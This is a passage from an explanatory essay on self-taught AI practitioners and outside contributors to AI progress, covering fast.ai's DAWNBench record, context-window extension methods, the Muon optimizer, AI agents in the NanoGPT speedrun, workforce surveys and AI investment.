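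- Engineers who retrained. In Modern Descartes' *My Path to Machine Learning*, a programmer describes leaving the software company HubSpot in 2016 and learning from Michael Nielsen's free online textbook and two researchers' blogs. Many of the ideas were already familiar, some of them from image processing in graduate school.
- Hobbyists with no technical degree. Robbie Barrat, a high school student in West Virginia, taught a neural network to write rap lyrics. Dworetzky, in *Q&A*, tells how an Nvidia executive read about the project and the company offered Barrat an internship straight after graduation.

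Free courses probably made the most difference to hobbyists like Barrat, who had few other ways to learn AI. Without the courses, a physicist could still have learned it from papers and colleagues, perhaps a few months later.

### Three careers

Alec Radford, the lead author of the 2018 paper behind OpenAI's GPT models, has no doctorate and learned deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, mostly outside class. In 2011 he entered Olin College, an engineering school near Boston with about 400 students. According to Pressman (2023), in *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot revolution*, he and his friend Slater Victoroff spent their nights on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. AlexNet's victory in 2012 convinced Radford that deep learning had reached a turning point. The pair's contest results brought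 in paying customers, and in 2014 they dropped out to run Indico, a company they had started in their dorm room. Bauman (2025), in *The People Are in the Computer*, writes that Radford now holds a bachelor's degree from Olin, while other accounts say he never graduated.

Few people could have studied the field at a university in 2012, when Wojciech Zaremba, later a co-founder of OpenAI, was looking for a doctoral programme. Ward quotes him in *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI* as saying that only three universities in the world were cultivating it: Toronto, Montreal and New York University. When a subject grows faster than universities can teach it, most newcomers have to teach themselves.

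Radford soon had expert help from Soumith Chintala, a researcher in Yann LeCun's group, who advised him on his first well-known paper. In 2016 Radford joined OpenAI, and he told *Continuum* (2016), the magazine of his old school, Cistercian Preparatory School, that this was "kind of similar to joining a graduate program". One of Indico's investors told Pressman that Radford's research was heading towards costs of billions of dollars, which no Boston startup could have paid.

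Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, has no degree. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recounts dropping out of university and later winning a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to work on their own projects. He learned about neural networks at a seminar that Nielsen ran while writing the free textbook, and Nielsen then treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah spent about a week on one email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in Montreal, who accepted him as a doctoral student. He went to Google instead and was an intern there for two years. He later led a research team at OpenAI and left to help found Anthropic.

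Olah advises almost everyone who asks him about this route to go to university instead, because few people have the discipline to work for years without outside pressure. He also says that the field was easier to enter when he did because it was much smaller, and that nearly all American work visas require a degree.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, has written the most detailed account of the learning process. UND Today's *So key to what I was able to do later* (2023) mentions that he took university classes while still in high school. After leaving MIT, he became chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. He was an expert programmer, but for OpenAI's first three years he made little progress in machine learning. His *How I became a machine learning practitioner* describes a first attempt in 2017, when he tried to train a network to imitate human players of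 the video game Dota. Small bugs kept corrupting his results without his noticing, and a colleague eventually got better results without using his code.

In late 2018 Brockman took three months off to study. He worked through the language modules of a curriculum that OpenAI had written for its own trainees, trained an LSTM and then a transformer, and read papers line by line. His breakthrough came from making GPT-1 generate text faster. The change affected every part of the program, and by the time it worked he understood the whole model. He felt ready to learn from the experts around him only after this, and two of OpenAI's leading researchers agreed to advise him.

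All three men studied alone for a time and then worked beside experts, so free resources replaced only the early part of formal training. Their careers show that this route is possible, but they are famous because they succeeded, and nobody knows how many people took the same steps and gave up.

### What the free resources supply

For the 2009 study of neural networks on graphics cards, the researchers had to write much of their own software. A newcomer outside a university would also have needed an explanation of the methods, access to recent papers, data and a suitable computer. Within about ten years, all of these were available for free.

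The first of these open resources were explanations. Andrew Ng, a co-author of that 2009 study, taught a free online machine learning course at Stanford in 2011 that enrolled more than 100,000 people, according to the *Courses* page of his website. The next year he and Daphne Koller founded Coursera, which offers university courses online. Ng started a second company, DeepLearning.AI, in 2017, and says more than seven million people have learned AI through his courses.

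Jeremy Howard, a former president of Kaggle, and Rachel Thomas, who has a doctorate in mathematics, aimed their teaching at programmers instead. On the fast.ai *About* page, they say they want to get more people from all backgrounds involved in deep learning. Students need a year of coding experience and high school mathematics to take Howard's course, *Practical Deep Learning* (2022). The first part has nine lessons of about 90 minutes each. By the end of the second lesson, students have trained a model on data they collected themselves and put it online. They learn the theory later, when they need it. Howard reports that hundreds of thousands of people have taken fast.ai's courses and that some went on to jobs at Google Brain and OpenAI, but he does not say how many got such jobs.

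Researchers post papers online as free preprints before a journal has reviewed them, so an outsider can read about a new method on the same day as an expert. This worked best while companies published their methods, but they now reveal much less about how they train their best models. Open code libraries supply tested building blocks. With PyTorch, a learner can describe a network in a few lines and let the library handle the details of running it on a GPU.

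Kaggle supplies problems, data and a score. It launched in 2010 and had run more than 200 competitions by 2017, many with cash prizes, and contestants share their strategies and code, according to Nashville Software School's *Kaggle Releases First 'State Of Data Science & Machine Learning' Report* (2017). A good ranking also partly substitutes for a degree. An analysis on a Harvard website points out that self-taught people can build a public record on Kaggle and attract recruiters, which is how Radford and Victoroff found their customers.

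Free cloud GPUs removed the cost of hardware. Howard's students run their programs through a web browser on Kaggle or a similar service. He advises most of them against training models on their own computers because setting up the software is hard.

Open-weight models save the learner most of the computation. The learner takes a model that a company has already trained and briefly continues its training on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with one billion parameters on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A graphics card that sustains 10¹³ operations per second can do this in about ten minutes, but it would need almost 1,900 years to train Chinchilla from the beginning. A learner with free resources can therefore do a great deal with existing models, but even a good course doesn't provide the computing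 power to produce a frontier model.

### Why deep learning is easier to enter than many sciences

Small-scale AI experiments are quick and cheap. A chemist needs a laboratory, and a medical researcher may wait years for trial results. Someone fine-tuning a small model can test an idea in the morning and try a better one that afternoon, which leaves room for many mistakes. Public benchmarks then show whether the idea worked. Anyone can run the same test, and a student's high score counts as much as a professor's.

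The mathematics needed for useful work is also modest. Suppose a model predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by a single weight *w*, and its loss is (*wx* − *y*)². The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is

2*x*(*wx* − *y*)

With *w* = 1, *x* = 2 and a correct answer of 6, the model predicts 2 and the slope is −16. Because the slope is negative, a larger *w* would reduce the loss. Raising *w* by 1.6, a tenth of the slope's size, brings it to 2.6 and improves the prediction to 5.2. A large network repeats this step for billions of weights, and a library such as PyTorch calculates all the slopes automatically. Brockman names linear algebra and probability as the fundamentals a programmer needs, and most engineering students learn both.

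Olah compares research-level mathematics to a mountain that takes years to climb, because each result rests on many earlier ones. Deep learning was a much smaller mountain in 2012 because so much of it was new. He thinks better explanations could make other fields easier to learn too, and he helped found the journal *Distill* to publish them. Programming skill also carries over directly to deep learning. Elsewhere on his blog, Brockman argues that great engineers can contribute as much as great researchers, because the field is about building and studying software.

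The subject is hard to master, even though it is easy to enter. Brockman found that a network with a bug often still trains, only worse than it should, and a beginner cannot tell whether the problem is a bug or a bad idea. Olah says that people pass on much of the technique by programming together. Experiments near the frontier are also expensive, so a self-taught person who wants to work on frontier models usually has to join an organisation that owns the chips needed.

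### What practitioners' surveys show

Kaggle (2017) received more than 16,000 responses to its first survey of people who work with data. Among employed data scientists, 59% had started learning outside a university (32% with an online course and 27% on their own), and 30% had started at university. But in Kaggle's 2020 survey, more than 68% of data scientists held a master's degree or a doctorate.

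Both can be true because one survey question was about where people first learned the subject and the other was about their highest degree in any subject. A biologist with a doctorate who first learned from Ng's course counts as self-taught in the first and highly educated in the second. In the 2017 survey, almost 42% of respondents had a master's degree and 15.6% had a doctorate, or about 58% together. If those shares held among the employed data scientists, at least 17% (59 + 58 − 100) had an advanced degree but had started outside a university. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 34%.

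Towards Data Science's *The State of Data Science and Machine Learning, Part 1* lists mathematics, statistics and computer science as the most common undergraduate majors in a survey of data workers. In Kaggle's 2019 survey, 90% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree (Business Over Broadway, 2020), but only 21% named a university among the places where they had taken data science courses. Coursera was the most common answer at 44%, and 15% named fast.ai. Respondents could name several places and count courses they had only begun.

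The share of respondents with advanced degrees depends heavily on who answers the survey. The table adds *2020 State of Data Science* (2020) and *2021 State of Data Science Report* (2021), two surveys by Anaconda, which distributes data analysis software. The last Kaggle figure comes from *State of ML & Data Science 2021* (2021).

| Survey | Respondents | Master's or doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, 2017 | All | 58% |
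| Kaggle, 2019 | All | 63% |
| Kaggle, 2020 | Data scientists | over 68% |
| Kaggle, 2021 | Data scientists | over 62% |
| Anaconda, 2020 | All | about 56% |
| Anaconda, 2021 | All | 34% |

The share of Anaconda's respondents with advanced degrees fell by two fifths in a year, too fast to reflect a real change in the profession. The 2021 survey reached a different mix of people, including more young ones, and a quarter of respondents were under 25. The fall in Kaggle's figures after 2020 is small enough to have a similar cause, although Kaggle interprets its data as showing that work without an advanced degree is becoming more common.

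Kaggle's own sample has a more specific bias, because Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019) reports a survey of "its community", the members of a website for people who like to learn and compete online. A researcher who learned everything in a doctoral programme has less reason to join, so the survey probably overstates how many people began with online courses. Huyen, in *4.3 Resources*, makes the same point about the high rating that Kaggle's users gave to Kaggle competitions as a way to learn. They rated a college education only slightly more useful than video tutorials and blogs, and put projects, courses and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow at the top. Answers from employed data scientists also leave out everyone who tried to teach themselves and never found a job.

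In 2021, fewer than 5% of the data scientists had no education beyond high school. The typical self-taught data scientist is therefore a graduate who changed subjects, and hobbyists like Barrat are rare. Most data scientists work on things like sales forecasts, so even a perfect survey of them would not show who builds frontier models.

### Who works at the laboratories

The companies that build frontier models publish little about their staff, but Anthropic states on its careers page that about half its technical staff had no prior machine learning experience, about half have doctorates, and many employees never went to college. It asks applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or work on open-source software at the top of their résumés.

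Anthropic does not publish how much the two halves overlap, so we cannot tell from its statement how many of the newcomers were physicists and how many were programmers. The halves could overlap completely, with every newcomer holding a doctorate in another field, or not at all. If having a doctorate were unrelated to prior experience, a quarter of the technical staff would have a doctorate but no prior experience in machine learning, and another quarter would have neither. The statement is also a recruitment text, written to encourage people who might not otherwise apply, and "technical staff" may include people who run computers or build products. Still, Anthropic adds that all its papers have engineers among the authors, often as first author, which would be hard to explain if newcomers did only supporting work.

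OpenAI's team had a similar mix in 2019. Brockman wrote that a quarter of it mainly used software skills, a quarter mainly used machine learning skills and half used both. He also knew from OpenAI's training programmes that software engineers with good mathematical foundations could become machine learning engineers after a few months of self-study.

Companies had little choice but to hire self-taught people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field, shows that 288 new AI doctoral graduates from the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024. That count comes from a survey of university departments and leaves out Europe and Asia, but a few hundred graduates a year, divided among all companies, cannot fill the technical jobs at several large laboratories. Without self-taught applicants, the laboratories would have had to grow more slowly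 or teach more people themselves.

It is less clear how much of this depended on free courses. People who join Anthropic with no machine learning experience learn it mostly from colleagues, and OpenAI wrote its own curriculum. Open resources let programmers show a company that they can do the work before it hires them, and find out whether they enjoy it. That saves both sides time and money, but a rich company could have paid for more training instead.

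Universities have since begun to train more people in AI. Stanford HAI counts 82% more American master's graduates in AI-related software subjects in 2024 than in 2022, though the category is broad and includes ordinary computer programming. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% over the same period, and all of the increase went to academia. The self-taught share of newcomers may therefore fall even if the number of self-taught people keeps growing.

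### Learning to use AI and learning to build it

Millions of people now take AI courses, but most are not learning to build models. Stanford HAI defines AI literacy as understanding what AI is, how to use it and what its risks are, and AI education as literacy plus the technical skills to build AI. It reports that many people acquire AI skills through online courses, professional certificates and experience at work. On the networking site LinkedIn, literacy skills have grown faster than engineering skills in most countries, including the United States and India. The United Arab Emirates, Chile and South Africa are exceptions.

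Even LinkedIn's engineering category is loosely defined. The three fastest-growing engineering skills in the United States in 2025 were "AI agents", "AI productivity" and "AI strategy", and a person can list any of them without having trained a model. Members write their own profiles, so the data also reflect what they think employers want to read.

Course enrolments give an even more inflated impression. Coursera (2025) announced more than 10 million enrolments in courses on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with 12 new enrolments every minute, or about 6.3 million a year. But according to the same announcement, learners had spent just over 10 million hours on these skills since ChatGPT's launch, or about one hour per enrolment.

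The video lessons in the first part of Howard's course last 13.5 hours. Since the average enrolment lasted one hour, at most 7% can have lasted that long, and the real figure must be lower because this limit assumes that all the others took no time at all. Most people who enrolled can't have got past an introduction, but there could still be up to about 700,000 serious students, many times the number of new AI doctorates.

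Of the seven professional certificates in the announcement, one requires no technical background, and others cover office software, product management and business leadership. The certificates for developers teach them to build applications with models that other companies have trained. Graduates may spread the use of AI and bring its makers more revenue, but they have not learned how to make a better model.

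## What contributors outside the large laboratories have added

Free courses, code and models let people work on AI without joining a company that trains frontier models. These outside contributors include hobbyists and students, but also professors and the staff of small companies and nonprofits, so many of them are not self-taught. They may have made the best models better, or they may mainly have helped more people use and copy what the large laboratories had already built. The argument that they raise the frontier has four premises:

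1. When more people work on AI, they try more ideas.
2. Some of those ideas work.
3. The ideas that work reach the largest models.
4. The large laboratories would not have found the same ideas about as soon.

Popular versions of the argument usually leave out the last premise, but the counterfactual test depends on it.

### fast.ai and the DAWNBench record

In 2017 Stanford University opened DAWNBench, a public contest in training neural networks. Most benchmarks then measured only accuracy, whereas this one compared the time and cost of training, as Stanford DAWN's *An End-to-End Deep Learning Benchmark and Competition* explains. In the main event, entrants trained a network on ImageNet, the photographs behind AlexNet, until its five best guesses included the right label 93% of the time. Researchers already knew how to reach that accuracy, so the contest rewarded speed and not new capability.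 Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* lists the results, including these:

| Date | Entrant | Chips | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Stanford | 8 Nvidia K80 | 10 days 4 hours |
| January 2018 | DIUx, a Pentagon innovation unit | 8 Nvidia V100 | 14 hours 38 minutes |
| April 2018 | fast.ai and students | 8 Nvidia V100 | 2 hours 57 minutes |
| April 2018 | Google | Half of a TPU cluster | 31 minutes |
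| September 2018 | fast.ai and DIUx | 128 Nvidia V100 | 18 minutes |
| December 2018 | Huawei | 128 Nvidia V100 | 9 minutes |

DIUx in January and fast.ai in April rented the same type of Amazon machine, so fast.ai's fivefold speedup over DIUx came from software. Part of it came from progressive resizing, which means training on small images first and larger ones later (Howard, 2018, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*). A 128-pixel square image has a third as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel one, so the early stages take about a third of the computation.

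fast.ai also won both training prizes in a contest on smaller images, with a method that most researchers had overlooked. Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory had found a way to train some networks five to ten times faster, but no academic venue had accepted the paper. Within a day of discussing it in Howard's class, a student named Sylvain Gugger had written a working version.

In the summer Howard, the former student Andrew Shaw and Yaroslav Bulatov of DIUx tried to beat Google's record. They used 128 GPUs, the same number of processors as Google. According to Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, the cost was only about $40 because the team rented spare capacity at a discount. They also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to squares before testing the network, which cut the time to reach the target by 23%.

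*A small team of student AI coders beats Google’s machine-learning code* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) described fast.ai as a group of part-time students. Several people behind the April entry were students on its course, but Howard had worked with machine learning for 25 years, and Bulatov had run experiments on Google's internal computing system. The team also took methods from Google, Nvidia and Tencent, used a software library from Facebook, and borrowed network settings from code that Amazon had published. Much of the winning method therefore came from large companies, and the outsiders combined these parts well.

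The record lasted about three months before Huawei halved the time with the same number of the same chips. There was plenty of room for such gains, as some ImageNet entries ran at as little as a tenth of their GPUs' peak speed, according to Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018). The contest's most lasting effect may have been on measurement, since its organisers later founded MLPerf, a larger speed benchmark, with companies and other universities.

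Howard concluded more broadly that important ideas have rarely needed big computers. His examples include dropout and batch normalization, two techniques that make networks easier to train. Both could be tested without much computing power, but dropout came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and batch normalization from Google, so ideas that need little computation do not necessarily come from amateurs. Matei Zaharia, one of the creators of DAWNBench, praised fast.ai's result but said that many AI tasks still need large amounts of data and computation.

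### Longer context windows

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in early 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Training a new model with a longer window was expensive, so people looked for a way to lengthen the window of an existing one.

The difficulty comes from how these models represent word order. In rotary position embedding, the model groups its internal numbers for each token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The pairs rotate at different speeds, and a pair with speed *θ* turns by *mθ* for a token at position *m*. The difference between two tokens' angles then depends only on how far apart they are. But LLaMA was trained only on positions up to 2,048, and at 4,096 tokens its predictions were no better than those of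 an untrained model.

Position interpolation avoids the unfamiliar positions by squeezing the longer text into the old range:

new position = *m* × *L* / *L*′

*L* is the length of the old window and *L*′ the length of the new one. To extend the window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the program divides every position by four, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000 and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. The model was not trained on fractional positions, but they lie between positions it was trained on, and it adapts to them quickly.

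In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (2023), Chen, Wong and colleagues tested position interpolation at Meta. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with this method, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity (the loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens) of 6.95 with an 8,192-token window. Ordinary fine-tuning took ten times as many steps and gave 7.69, worse than the original model's 7.20 on short texts. Position interpolation worked for windows of up to 32,768 tokens.

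Just before publishing, Chen and colleagues at Meta learned that a hobbyist with the pseudonym kaiokendev had blogged about the same idea and used it to extend a model's context window to 8,192 tokens. The idea takes one line of code to implement. kaiokendev had been reading academic papers and trying a series of fixes, using a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power and changes only a small number of added parameters. The Meta team used 32 GPUs for most of its 8,192-token models and 128 for everything larger, and it supplied a mathematical explanation and far more tests. The pseudonym makes it hard to know whether kaiokendev was a self-taught amateur or a trained researcher working in their spare time.

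Other outsiders soon improved on the method. Position interpolation slows all the clock hands equally, which blurs the fast ones that tell neighbouring tokens apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, therefore changed each speed separately:

new speed = (1 − *γ*) × *θ*/*s* + *γ* × *θ*

Here *s* is *L*′/*L*, the factor by which the window grows. For LLaMA models, hands that make more than 32 turns within the old window have a *γ* of 1 and keep their speed, while hands that make less than one turn have a *γ* of 0 and slow down by the full factor *s*. Between these limits, *γ* rises linearly with the number of turns. A hand that makes 16.5 turns has a *γ* of 0.5, so it keeps 62.5% of its speed when the window grows fourfold. YaRN also slightly adjusts how sharply the model's attention is concentrated on particular tokens. It needed a tenth of the training text and 40% of the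 training steps of earlier methods, and extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens.

Much of this work first appeared on internet forums. According to EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective, two of the steps towards YaRN were Reddit posts and another was a proposed code change on GitHub. Peng and Quesnelle worked at Nous Research, a small developer of open models. One co-author belonged to EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and another listed no institution.

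The ideas went from a forum to large companies' models within months. Before the YaRN paper came out, Meta's Code Llama already used one of the earlier variants and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used another. DeepSeek later used YaRN itself to extend DeepSeek-V3's context window. All three models are open-weight; the developers of the leading closed models do not disclose how they handle long texts.

### Muon and the NanoGPT contest

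Muon is the strongest example of an outside idea that reached very large models. It is an optimizer, the part of the training program that uses the slopes of the loss to decide how far to move each weight. For over a decade, most developers used another optimizer, Adam, which treats the weights as one long list even though they form matrices.

Muon works on whole matrices. The slopes for a layer also form a matrix, *G*, which one can break down into directions and strengths:

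*G* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

*U* and *V* contain the directions, and Σ contains the strength of each. Often a few strong directions dominate the change. Muon uses *UV*ᵀ instead, which keeps the directions but makes them all equally strong, so the weaker ones also contribute to learning.

Calculating *U* and *V* exactly is slow on a GPU, but repeated matrix multiplication gives a good approximation. A textbook version replaces each strength *x* with 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, approaching 1. The multiplications do this for all the strengths at once, without working out the directions separately.

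Keller Jordan and others developed the Muon optimizer for a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants compete to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 chips. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote the code they start from. Jordan now works at OpenAI.

Academics then improved Muon's central step. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* recounts how Robert Gower, David Persson and the doctoral student Noah Amsel worked out the best formula for each round of multiplication. Muon's creators had used one good formula for every round. Persson came from classical numerical analysis and had not realised that he could contribute to machine learning. He is closer to the physicists who changed fields than to the popular picture of someone who learned from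 online videos. Neither this account nor METR's records how Jordan learned machine learning.

In April 2026 METR analysed the contest's whole history. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup that averages about 4.6% per record. The Simons Foundation gives a later record of 1.23 minutes.

One METR researcher, with help from an AI model, rated how original each record was. Shallow and moderate ideas together accounted for about 21-fold of the total 31-fold speedup, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. Shallow ideas included installing a newer version of a software library and changing a single setting. Record 12 saved about 30%, mainly by switching to a new library function for attention, the operation that lets tokens use information from one another.

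Most of the gain came from ideas that already existed. Techniques that contestants imported unchanged made training 6.7 times faster, those they adapted 3.0 times, and those they invented 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, because the contestants were still catching up with published research. About a third of the later records did.

These figures don't show how useful each idea is outside the contest. Muon accounts for only part of the small 1.6-fold gain from inventions, yet METR reports that the developers of two much larger Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. DeepSeek has since released a model trained with Muon too, according to the Simons Foundation. But a setting tuned for a model with 124 million parameters may be useless for one with a trillion. Since the largest efficiency gains come from scale-dependent methods, METR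 expects ideas like Muon to transfer to larger models, but not tricks that work only at small scale. The records also leave out failed ideas, so they can't show how many attempts a success takes.

Outsiders' work often goes unnoticed because laboratories have little reason to read a stranger's paper closely. Many published optimizers appeared to outperform Adam but found no users. The contest solved this problem because a record takes only minutes to check.

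### AI agents as contestants

AI agents have begun to compete with the volunteers. METR counts four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an agent alongside a person. The agents came from four small teams that build AI systems for research. One of them, Station, found that a setting in the program had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none contained a new invention. This is only weak evidence that agents lack originality, because if a third of recent records contain an invention, four picked at random would contain none about one time in five. It is also unclear how much the people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

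Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a later experiment in which agents completed 153 runs without human guidance on a related contest for optimizers. A lower score is better. The starting score was 3,290 and the best human score was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in a run of almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. No agent matched the human record, but the differences between successive models are so large that a new model may soon beat it. Some of the agents' ideas may have come from human solutions in their training data, a problem METR raises for all such contests.

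The work behind most of the contest's speedup is becoming easier to automate. An AI agent can try hundreds of settings and import known techniques, so volunteers who mainly did such work will make less difference unless they run agents themselves, and the cost of running them is another barrier. Present evidence suggests that inventions like Muon are harder to automate, but they were always a small part of what volunteers contributed.

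### Would someone else have found the same ideas?

Kaiokendev and Meta discovered position interpolation within weeks of each other, so neither was indispensable to the basic idea. Meta would still have published it in June 2023 without kaiokendev, and the absence of either would have delayed it by a few weeks at most. Meta's larger tests would have been harder to replace.

An extra searcher helps more when fewer people are already looking. Suppose each person would need five years on average to find an idea and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. Ten people searching independently would find it in six months on average, and an eleventh would bring the discovery forward by about 17 days. If only one person were searching, a second would bring it forward by two and a half years. Outsiders therefore add little on problems that every laboratory is working on, such as longer context in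 2023, and much more on ideas that the laboratories neglect.

Smith's rejected training method was neglected in this sense, and Muon may have been too. Researchers had tried to replace Adam for ten years. In 2018, Google researchers published Shampoo, an optimizer that, like Muon, takes the matrix structure into account, so Amsel overstated a little when telling the Simons Foundation that nobody had thought of looking at the problem in quite this way. Someone would probably have found a fast version eventually, but the long search suggests it could have taken years.

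### Models, computing power and papers

Counting models by who built them may understate what outsiders have added, because the count shows who paid for the training runs rather than where the ideas came from. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies produced 87, universities produced one, and collaborations and other organisations produced the rest. Kimi K2 counts as an industry model, although its optimizer came from an open contest.

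Universities, however, produce most of the 100 most-cited AI papers each year, and industry's count fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This is probably partly because companies now publish less. In 2025, the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models kept their training code private. Citation rankings are also misleading, because they leave out good methods that companies don't publish.

The large laboratories' secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to contribute. kaiokendev could experiment with LLaMA's context window only because people outside Meta had the model's weights, and the first NanoGPT contestants made most of their progress with published techniques. Outsiders who cannot see the laboratories' work may spend months on problems the laboratories have already solved.

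Even with full access to the methods, few outsiders could test them at scale. In 2020 Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed called this unequal access to computing power the "compute divide". They found that after 2012 large companies and elite universities became more prominent at leading computer science conferences, at the expense of less prestigious universities. Training Grok 4 took nearly two billion times as much computation as a 1.43-minute record run on eight H100s, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if the chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

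Lack of computing power affected the successful cases too. Peng and colleagues didn't have enough to train their 128,000-token model separately, so they built it by continuing training from a finished 64,000-token one. Outsiders can get round the problem by looking for ideas that already show a benefit in small models and leaving companies to test them at full size. This approach worked for Muon, but it can't work for methods that help only in large models, because outsiders can't discover those by experiment.

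Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, so more people are almost certainly trying more ideas. But this growth doesn't establish how much contributors outside the large laboratories have added, because many of these efforts attract little attention. Of the 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025, fewer than 4% had at least ten stars, the site's equivalent of a "like".

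More papers can even slow progress if they take up the time of the people who must pick out the good ones. In October 2026 arXiv, the main server for free preprints, limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and they rose again that month despite the limit. This is less of a problem for contests with automatic scoring, but they exist only for questions with a simple numerical answer.

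### AI since 2012 without outside contributors

If nobody outside the large laboratories had contributed anything since 2012, the effect on AI progress would depend mainly on whether universities count as outside. If they do, AlexNet would not have existed, since its three authors worked at the University of Toronto. Google was already training large networks on thousands of processors and would probably have discovered how well deep learning works eventually, but without academic research it would have had fewer ideas and almost no one to hire. A delay of several years seems likely, though there is no good way to calculate it.

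If only hobbyists, small companies and independent groups disappear, the delay is much shorter. Suppose, generously, that Muon halves the compute needed to train a large model and that nobody else would ever have found anything like it. If effective compute grows between 10-fold and 50-fold a year, losing Muon would delay progress by two to four months. Position interpolation would have arrived within weeks anyway, and Huawei's result suggests that fast.ai's record brought progress forward by a few months on one image-recognition task. Even a handful of further ideas as good as Muon would bring the total delay to perhaps a year or two over the whole period, and less if the laboratories had found some of them independently.

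This estimate leaves out help that is hard to trace. EleutherAI's volunteers used rotary position embedding in their own models before Google adopted it for PaLM and Meta for LLaMA. The volunteers also assembled The Pile, a collection of text that Meta's team used to fine-tune its longer-context models. The laboratories could have paid their own staff to do such work, but it would have taken some time.

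Outside contributors have done much more to spread AI than to advance its frontier. The Simons Foundation reports that the Muon optimizer and an academic refinement of it have helped cut the cost of matching GPT-2 to $48. This puts a complete training run within a student's budget, though for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, the same methods are one improvement among many.

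## Public attention as a source of money, people and users

Large developers can spend billions of dollars on computing only if investors and customers supply the money. The popular explanation is that public attention brought in this money, along with talent, after a program beat a champion at the board game Go and a chatbot wrote passable essays. People who give this explanation often treat attention, investment, hype and adoption as one thing, although one can rise while another falls.

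### Attention, investment, hype and adoption

Public attention is how much people outside the field notice AI. Researchers measure it by counting news articles and web searches, or by surveying people. These measures are crude. Google Trends, for instance, scales search interest so that the peak is 100, so it shows when interest rose but not how many people searched.

Totals for AI investment depend heavily on what they include. Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, counting acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding rounds and public offerings. If one company buys another for $10 billion, the total rises by $10 billion, even though the purchase itself pays for no new chips or researchers. Capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, is closer to what training requires. Companies define capex differently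 in their earnings announcements, so Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses cash spending and new finance leases from their official filings. Hyperscalers are companies that run enormous data centers, here Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capex has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

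Hype is expectation that exceeds what the technology delivers, so nobody can measure it until the results are in. High share prices relative to profits are a common warning sign. S&P Global (2026) finds that, by this measure, the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, looks more expensive by historical standards than the hyperscalers doing the spending.

Even careful estimates of how many people use AI disagree. For the United States, Stanford HAI gives 28.3% of the population in a comparison between countries and 56% of adults in a survey. Much of this use is light. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month, the average answer was $125 but the median was $11.40. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, and the millions of users who pay nothing provide no money for chips.

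### The argument step by step

The case for attention as a cause has four premises:

1. Demonstrations of what AI can do make people outside the field take notice.
2. Some of these people then invest, join the field, use the products or support AI politically.
3. Developers turn this support into chips and research that they would not otherwise have had.
4. The extra chips and research produce better models, which attract more attention.

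A loop like this can magnify progress without having started it. Suppose an improvement of 10 points on some scale of capability attracts enough extra money to add another 3 points, which attract enough to add 0.9, and so on. The total is 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14.3 points. Attention then accounts for 4.3 points, all of which depend on the original 10. When a technology disappoints, the same loop can reduce funding and slow progress.

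### The funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s

Interest in AI and funding for it have fallen at least twice, in periods now called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and that building robots as a route to general intelligence was not worth supporting. One of his main objections was that programs worked on toy problems but failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 30 choices at each step, ten steps give about 600 trillion sequences. The BBC televised a debate on the report, and the government soon stopped funding AI at most British universities.

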